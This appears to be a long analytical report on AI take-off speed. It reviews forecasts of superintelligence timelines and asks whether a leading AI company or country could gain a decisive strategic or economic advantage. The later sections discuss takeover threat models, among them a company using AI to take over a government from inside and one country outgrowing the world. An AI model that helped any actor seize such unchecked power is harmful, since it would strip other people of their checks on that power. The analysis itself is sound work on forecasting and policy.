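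One of these proposed measures, ARC-AGI-3, supports Wu's point. It tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar game-like puzzles. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 62.7% with its standard set-up in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Whether the model appears to have mastered the test therefore presumably depends on the software around it and the version of the test.

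Wu also doubts that AI can supply the training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, made the kind of comparison Ho and Whitfill had called for. They compared data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But Patel found that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in any other subject, so AI could take it over along with the rest of their job.

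The analogy is weakest on how much time and computing power it takes to check an idea. A computer can check a proof with little computation, and thousands of agents can work on a conjecture without slowing one another down. But testing an idea for training a leading model may require a run that takes months, and thousands of AI researchers would have to share the machines. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this shortage of experiments.

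OpenAI's figures suggest that AI has progressed less evenly in AI research than in mathematics. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. All three kinds of work have fairly clear criteria for success, so clear criteria alone aren't enough for AI to do well. People still do the part of research that corresponds to Ord's good questions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

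### Weak spots

GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4, still falls short in other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it trails an older model, Claude Fable 5.1, in software engineering.

Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for such failings systematically by writing 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions had to stump at least one of several leading models from the first half of 2026, and at least three of four people had to solve the original question in each group.

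The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which a model passed a group of four question variants only if it gave four correct answers to each variant. The same five models passed only 86% of the groups on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%, and the worst of the 18 passed 19%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers, and longer thinking did little to prevent them. With more thinking, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

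These results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, which is lower than the top models' single-try scores, and nobody tested how often a person gets sixteen in a row. People and models also fail on different kinds of questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy.

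AI's weakness in vision is uneven. On *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra beat people by 7 percentage points on questions about which objects in a scene are closer and by 14 on questions about how many are near a given point, though the model and the people answered different subsets of questions. The gaps Kelly and colleagues found are also closing quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed for 50% of their groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed for 74%.

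### From single fields to general ability

In little more than a year, AI went from matching the best school pupils in mathematics to solving a problem that professionals had failed to solve for 90 years. This happened without fully automated AI research. If automation made AI progress ten times as fast, a step of the same size could take about six weeks. AI could improve as quickly in other fields if, as in Go and mathematics, answers can be checked automatically with little compute and there are plenty of problems to practise on. Much of AI research meets these conditions, at least where small experiments are informative.

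These times can't be applied to every field, because the table includes only fields where AI has already won. Video editing, for example, has no end date yet. In subjects with no natural way to check the work, companies pay experts to build practice tasks and marking schemes for one type of work at a time, such as cross-border company buyouts. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes this industry in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* and expects even superintelligence to have uneven abilities. AI agents are beginning to help build the tasks, so the process may speed up, but some tasks still need people who know the trade.

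The chess record also doesn't show whether progress would accelerate after AGI. A chess program that beats the world champion is no better at writing chess programs, so the steady gain of 47 points a year came without the feedback loop that Good described. AI research is the one field where passing human level could shorten the time AI takes to pass it in all the others.

Uneven progress also affects when take-off appears to begin. AI will count as AGI only once it matches people in the fields where it improves most slowly, and by then it will be far better than people at mathematics and probably at much of programming. Take-off measured from that point could be short simply because few fields are left to improve, and much of the upheaval would already have happened. An outsider who waits to buy anything until people generally agree that AGI has arrived may start after AI has taken over most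 AI research.

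## What forecasters and experts expect

Most AI forecasts give only a date for AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also estimates how long AI would take to get from each milestone to the next. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

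### The forecast behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast* how they timed the last part of the scenario. They assumed that a "superhuman coder" would exist in March 2027, an AI that does the best human coder's work faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. For each later milestone, they estimated how many years human researchers would need to reach it without AI help or extra computing power for training. They also estimated how much AI would speed up software progress at each milestone, then simulated progress through all the milestones with the speed-up increasing along the way.

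| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software progress | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

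For example, during the step that would take humans 19 years, the speed-up grows from 25 times to 250 times. If it grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of human work, the step takes 19 × (1/25 − 1/250)/ln 10, or about 0.3 years. That is close to the four months between the two median dates.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast was that superintelligence would arrive about a year after a superhuman coder, but their 80% interval for its arrival ran from June 2027 to after 2100. They thought humans might need anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years for the last step alone. They later warned that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Their take-off also starts before AGI, since a superhuman coder needn't be able to choose research directions or do other professions' work, so the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than the full year.

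*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a one-year take-off would last about 18 months. Kokotajlo's own median estimate of the take-off's length was still about a year, and Lifland's was about two.

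A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as it had predicted. It raised its overall figure to 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. But all of these grades concern the run-up to take-off, and nobody can yet grade the forecast of the take-off itself.

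### From faster coding to dates

The group has since built a new model, which originally relied on METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) instead gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

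The first milestone is now the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A simplified version of the model needs only three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians were these:

- AI already made programmers twice as fast.
- The gain over unaided work (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months.
- An Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold uplift.

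The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the longer doubling time partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

In the full model, AI next has to acquire "research taste", the judgement to pick good experiments and interpret the results. Better automated research raises effective compute, which makes the AI better at research. The simulation continues to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a demanding version of AGI that matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, and to superintelligence. The August version also allows for the time it takes to train a new AI system before anyone can benefit from better software,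 which makes very fast take-offs less likely.

Lifland and Halstead then adjust the results by hand. Lifland shortens the take-off because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. For the same reason, Halstead caps the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in most simulated runs. Halstead also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for unforeseen delays. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, all these forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible.

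In August the three still disagreed widely about when the process would start. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the group published much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a unanimous forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

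The two sets of odds imply a short gap between the milestones. If a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, then TED-AI also arrives by that date in five out of seven cases where SAR does.

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has already sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a reconstruction of the scenario reaches this pace only around April 2027. Lifland's group then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

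| Method | Median date or estimate for SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only simulated runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
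| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least secure because it depends on the few simulations that matched the observed speed-up, which the group had thought improbable. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have sped progress up this much by November. If METR's estimate is too high, or if the speed-up was a one-off gain, keeping only the matching runs makes the date for SAR too early. When the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

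The other methods are less exposed to this problem, and most of them still point to 2027. But they extrapolate over a short period, and several use Anthropic's data. The group's views have also been unstable. In January 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. Ten months later, Lifland put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% or more.

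The assumption that nobody slows down may not hold either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests these waits in the AI Futures Project's take-off model. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is still a large addition for an outsider who expects a take-off of about a year.

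### Christiano's change of view

In 2018, Paul Christiano expected a slow take-off, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubled in a single year. In November 2026, he told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

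World output can't complete a four-year doubling by late 2027, because it has been growing at only about 3% a year. If superintelligence arrived by then and output doubled within the following year, the take-off would be fast by Christiano's definition. It could still count as slow if factories and power stations took many years to catch up with the software. His forecast gives a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year.

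Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, except for the timing. That difference matters a great deal to an investor, because Christiano's earlier view implied that weaker AI would transform the economy first, giving outsiders years of visible warning.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. His forecast is less drastic than the AI Futures Project's because it allows for a SAR in 2027 followed by a take-off of two years or more. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly.

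These forecasts are not independent. Mowshowitz says many people revised their dates because of METR's report, and thinks they should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing a similar pace. Forecasters also influence one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), Olle Häggström says he shortened his timelines after recent events, and that Christiano's interview then led him to shorten them further. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, many of these forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

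### Reasons to expect a slower transition

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on the estimate of returns in computer chess, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They discussed the difference with Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil doubts that better AI can keep extracting more progress from a fixed pool of computers and real-world data over many orders of magnitude. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. This is mainly a forecast of a slow approach to AGI, which could still end in a fast take-off. But if software can't sustain the feedback by itself, the need for more chips and data would also slow progress after AGI.

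Karthik Tadepalli, whose model separates AI's efficiency from its capability, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains why he became less comfortable doing so. His most important objection concerns the gap between SAR and TED-AI. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, which is evidence about when SAR will arrive, but not evidence that a SAR could quickly learn law, medicine or management, where developers may have to collect data from the outside world. The AI Futures Project models that step as another stage of AI research.

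Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. As researchers become more productive, a company should give them more computing power for experiments, so Anthropic's computing power for experiments has probably grown faster than usual. He calculates that doubling the usual growth rate would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli finds better evidence of how much AI helps in a survey of OpenAI's researchers. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to each researcher working about 1.3 times as fast, far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's informal polls. His estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and he accepts that the true gain was probably higher.

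METR's measurements, even if all correct, don't answer his objection about the step from SAR to TED-AI. Kokotajlo expects that weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data will disappear quickly once research accelerates. Neither side has data from an AI that does all of AI research.

### Surveys and track records

Surveys of AI researchers cover far more people, but the main ones that asked about this gap are old. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how soon machines would greatly outdo every human in most professions. The 170 people who replied gave median answers of a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2022, and the median answer was a 60% chance within thirty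 years.

Researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also differed when the survey asked for the probability of AGI by a given year rather than the year by which AGI would reach a given probability. All these surveys predate AI agents that do a large part of a company's research, so they are better evidence of what researchers used to think than of how long take-off will last.

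People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate than those who expected slow progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd's own March 2025 article argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but its figures for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 were also too cautious.

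Forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey participants overestimated progress on benchmarks. For example, they predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

Todd scored company leaders' forecasts as slightly too optimistic, and suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Stretching a one-year take-off by the same factor would give one to three years. But the leaders were forecasting ordinary progress, and nobody has a track record of forecasting what happens after AI takes over AI research.

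## Whether a head start becomes permanent

According to the timing argument, a leader goes through take-off alone if its lead is longer than the take-off, and Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, the leader in Bostrom's historical examples was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, so a take-off lasting only days would probably be over before anyone else had started.

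Even a lead that is shorter than the take-off can become overwhelming if progress is fast enough. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and everyone's software doubles in efficiency every six months. The leader's software is then about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's (2^0.5). If efficiency instead doubles every two weeks, it doubles six and a half times in three months, and the leader's software is about 90 times as efficient.

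This ratio changes only if growth speeds up or slows down, because at a constant doubling time the leader and follower double equally often. In the earlier worked example, the first doubling takes three months, so a leader with a three-month lead is 2 times ahead when the follower starts. By the time the leader completes its tenth doubling, it is still 2 times ahead at *r* = 1, only 1.4 times ahead at *r* = 0.7, and 8 times ahead at *r* = 1.5, where the follower has completed only seven doublings. The follower stays three months behind in all three cases. This is why Bostrom thought that a second project could begin its take-off before the first had finished and still end up far inferior.

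Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, doubted that a small group could get far enough ahead to dominate. Inventors usually sell or lease a new technology because they earn more when more people use it, so the technology spreads. Like Hanson, Christiano expected a small group working alone to fall behind everyone else unless its advantage made up for its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends $100 billion a year would need to become 100 times as productive. An eightfold advantage would be far too small. A 90-fold advantage would come close if more efficient software made the whole company 90 times as productive, but the company would also need people, factories and materials.

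Grace adds that a very capable AI doesn't necessarily give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. All its copies together might be more capable than humanity, but if different owners control different copies, no one owner dominates.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Christiano pictured the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this picture but saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

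Kokotajlo's argument relies on military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should give the same advantage as 30 years did then. Leads of that length are common in technology. A project could keep its lead by using others' published discoveries while hiding its own, and investors or a parent company could support it during the few years when it had nothing to sell.

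In Kokotajlo's example, the leader starts one year ahead and is six months ahead midway through take-off. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo found a bigger mistake himself and explained it in 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas, and its rival would need a year to discover them independently. If general progress makes the rival ten times faster, it finds them in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader needs 1,000 secret ideas.

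Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each car accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind behind both cars provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks a lot.

The correction doesn't rule out dominance, because a shorter lead may be enough in a faster world. If power depends on how many secret ideas a project has, the shorter lead and the faster progress roughly cancel, and the outcome depends on how much of the progress happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead to dominate. In a software intelligence explosion, a company's own AI would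 do nearly all of its research, so its lead in time would shrink much less than in a take-off shared by the whole economy.

The leader also has to keep its secrets. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research, because they would still involve humans working in companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but it didn't have its own bomb until four years after the United States.

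This comparison is less reassuring for a leader whose rivals have good AI. Those rivals could use their AI to study a stolen design, and copying is easier than inventing. A stolen model is also a finished product, whereas the Soviet spies brought home plans that took a whole industry to carry out. Secrecy therefore protects a leader best when its rivals' AI is already far behind.

Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied in a review that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could take one over from inside, using AI to help it lobby and campaign. Chan and colleagues warn of something similar, the erosion of checks on power.

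### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate simply by getting richer. Tom Davidson gives two arguments for this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

The main argument is that AGI and robots would let countries turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth could then accelerate, although Davidson notes that most economists don't expect this. A larger economy pulls further ahead in relative terms if growth rates rise with size, but not if both economies grow at the same constant rate. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. Output becomes infinite when kY₀t reaches 1, which happens sooner for the larger country. If that country starts twice as large as its rival, it is 3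 times as large halfway to its own date and 11 times as large nine-tenths of the way there. Real growth would have to level off, but by then the leader might produce more than 99% of the world's output.

Trade makes this harder, because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States could reach it alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be 200/(200 + 75), or about 73%.

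No country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips without ASML's machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy soon doubled every year, it would recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

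Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. China and Japan grew faster than the United States in the 20th century partly because they could adopt technologies that others had already invented. AI companies help their rivals just by selling their products, since rivals can train their own models on the output. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, helped others build similar systems. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, so American AI companies would also want to sell to foreign factories, and many of the new robots would be built and owned abroad.

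A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many of these sales and make its own country poorer for a while. Davidson thinks a coalition of democracies might do this to authoritarian countries by extending today's limits on chip exports, and that a small group that had seized power might do it too. He also considers whether allies would hold back for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology could hold such a coalition together, and within a single country the government could prevent a split.

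Davidson's other argument is about resources nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first captured the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. It isn't clear that a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources, especially if others saw what was at stake. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that briefly produced 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system, and would keep it after other countries had caught up in technology.

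Davidson thinks it unlikely but possible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital before a rival caught up. The government would also have to let this happen. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson expected it to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company less than $2 trillion. He later decided that the nine months should start only after a software intelligence explosion, when AI would be better at designing machines that build machines. He therefore thought the company's chances were better than he had first estimated.

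### RAND's model of two economies

Davidson's main argument requires growth that keeps accelerating. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks more generally when a lead widens and when it closes. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its early economic lead widens by itself and rivals cannot catch up. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't imply that the leader can force anyone to do anything.

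The model has a leading economy and a following one, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (the technology gap, *x*), how widely they use it (the deployment gap, *z*) and how much hardware they have to run it on. Together with ordinary capital, these determine the gap in income. All the gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality and an income gap of 4.6 means that the leader is 100 times as rich. With the leader's initial advantages left out, and simpler letters than Sytsma's, the core of the model is

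rate of change of *x* = *px* + *bz*

rate of change of *z* = *cx* + *qz*

- *p* is the technology gap's effect on its own growth. It is negative if rivals copy the leader faster than the leader pulls away, and positive if better AI helps the leader to improve AI even faster.
- *q* is the same for deployment. Sytsma assumes that it is always negative.
- *b* measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it.
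- *c* measures how much better AI increases use.

When there is enough hardware, the gaps close only if *p* + *q* is negative and *p* × *q* is greater than *b* × *c*. Otherwise they widen.

Sytsma counts any positive *p* as an intelligence explosion. An explosion is enough for a decisive economic advantage, because *q* is negative, so *p* × *q* is negative and can't exceed *b* × *c*. But it isn't necessary. Suppose *p* and *q* are both −0.2, so that either gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years, and *b* and *c* are both 0.25. Then *p* × *q* is 0.04, which is less than *b* × *c* at 0.0625. The gaps widen anyway because using AI improves it faster than rivals can copy the improvements.

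Hardware shortages can help the follower at first, because the leader can't use its AI as widely as it would like. But the leader is richer and can afford to invest more in chips and data centres. If the added hardware leads to enough extra use and learning, the shortage ends up protecting the leader. Slow investment delays the widening of the gap between them but usually doesn't prevent it.

#### What the simulations showed

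Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random and initial advantages lasting 3 to 24 months. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the gaps tended to close and the percentage in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower.

| Initial advantage | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
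|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the gaps widen, but it makes an extreme gap more likely. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *p*. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause of the gap in another 80, and the loop between use and learning was the main cause in only two.

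These percentages depend largely on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew *p* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive *p* and were certain to diverge. When *p* was negative, slightly more than half the runs converged. No data exist for *b* and *c*, which he drew from the whole range between 0 and 1. He also assumed that AI can completely replace human labour, that it does what its owners want, and that followers don't try harder as they fall further behind. If followers did try harder, the gap might grow large and then stop growing.

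Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich. Sytsma based the highest value of *p* on Eth and Davidson's estimates of software progress, but assumed that copying by rivals would leave the leader with only a quarter of its extra speed. A leader that kept more would pull away sooner.

#### Why late intervention achieves less

Sytsma also reran the 100-fold cases with a policy response that began once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. Its strong version prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. The strong version of a milder policy, which limits how widely the leader can sell its AI in other countries, prevented the gap in only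 19% and 1% of these cases, respectively.

The results differ because most of these measures act on deployment and hardware, whereas in an intelligence explosion a wider technology gap makes the gap grow faster. Denial slows that feedback but rarely reverses it. Acting late also loses most of the time in which slower growth would help. As a simplified illustration, suppose the logarithm of the income gap grows at 30% a year and a policy cuts this to 24%. If the policy begins when the leader is five times as rich, the gap reaches 100-fold in 4.4 years instead of 3.5, so the policy gains less than 11 months. If it begins when the leader is twice as rich, the gap takes 7.9 years instead of 6.3, and the policy gains about 19 months.

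In Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial that began early prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps. He concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, which his results support best for intelligence explosions. In runs without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and delay reduced the effect of weaker denial more.

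### What past leads were worth

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, but it didn't take over the world. Commenters on Grace's summary disagree about whether it could have. One thinks the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and made more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A third points out that a government with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not take the risk.

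The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union, which other countries could outvote at the United Nations, refused. Four years wasn't long enough to make the monopoly permanent, at least for a country with few bombs and no wish to start another world war. An AI that could copy itself would multiply much faster than a factory could build bombs, but that wouldn't necessarily make the country that had it more willing to start a war.

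Britain's lead in industry lasted much longer. Britain banned exports of its new technology to protect that lead, but, as Kokotajlo recalls, spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. The gap, in RAND's terms, eventually closed as other countries industrialised, and by the end of the 19th century the United States had a larger economy than Britain. But Britain had already acquired an empire and a large share of the world's foreign investments, so a temporary lead in technology can have lasting effects on who owns what.

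Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would be easier to seal off than a whole economy. That is plausible for research, but a company that sells AI to millions of customers is hard to seal off, as Britain's factories were.

Technological gaps smaller than the one superintelligence could create have decided wars. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make attacking it very dangerous. To dominate such a country, the country leading in AI would need a reliable defence against those weapons as well as a bigger economy and better tanks.

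### How far ahead today's leaders are

The leading American companies are weeks or months apart. On Epoch AI's public capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Google passed it three and a half months later with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. OpenAI matched that score within about three weeks, and Anthropic exceeded it in February 2026. The lead changed twice more in the next month. These differences are mostly smaller than the margins of error, so no company was clearly ahead for long.

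China is further behind. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier between 2023 and January 2026 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were three months behind the best models. In early 2026, they were four months behind.

Other estimates differ. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which describes the performance gap between the United States and China as effectively closed.

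In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot published those results itself, so they may overstate the model's performance.

The next table shows how far ahead the leader would be at different doubling times for AI efficiency, if these gaps stayed the same length during take-off.

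| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Every 2 months | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks (OpenAI behind Google, late 2025) | 1.1 times | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 months (Google behind OpenAI, 2025) | 1.5 times | 3.4 | about 190 |
| 4 months (open-weight models, early 2026) | 1.6 times | 4 | about 400 |
| 7 months (Chinese models, average) | 2.2 times | 11 | about 37,000 |

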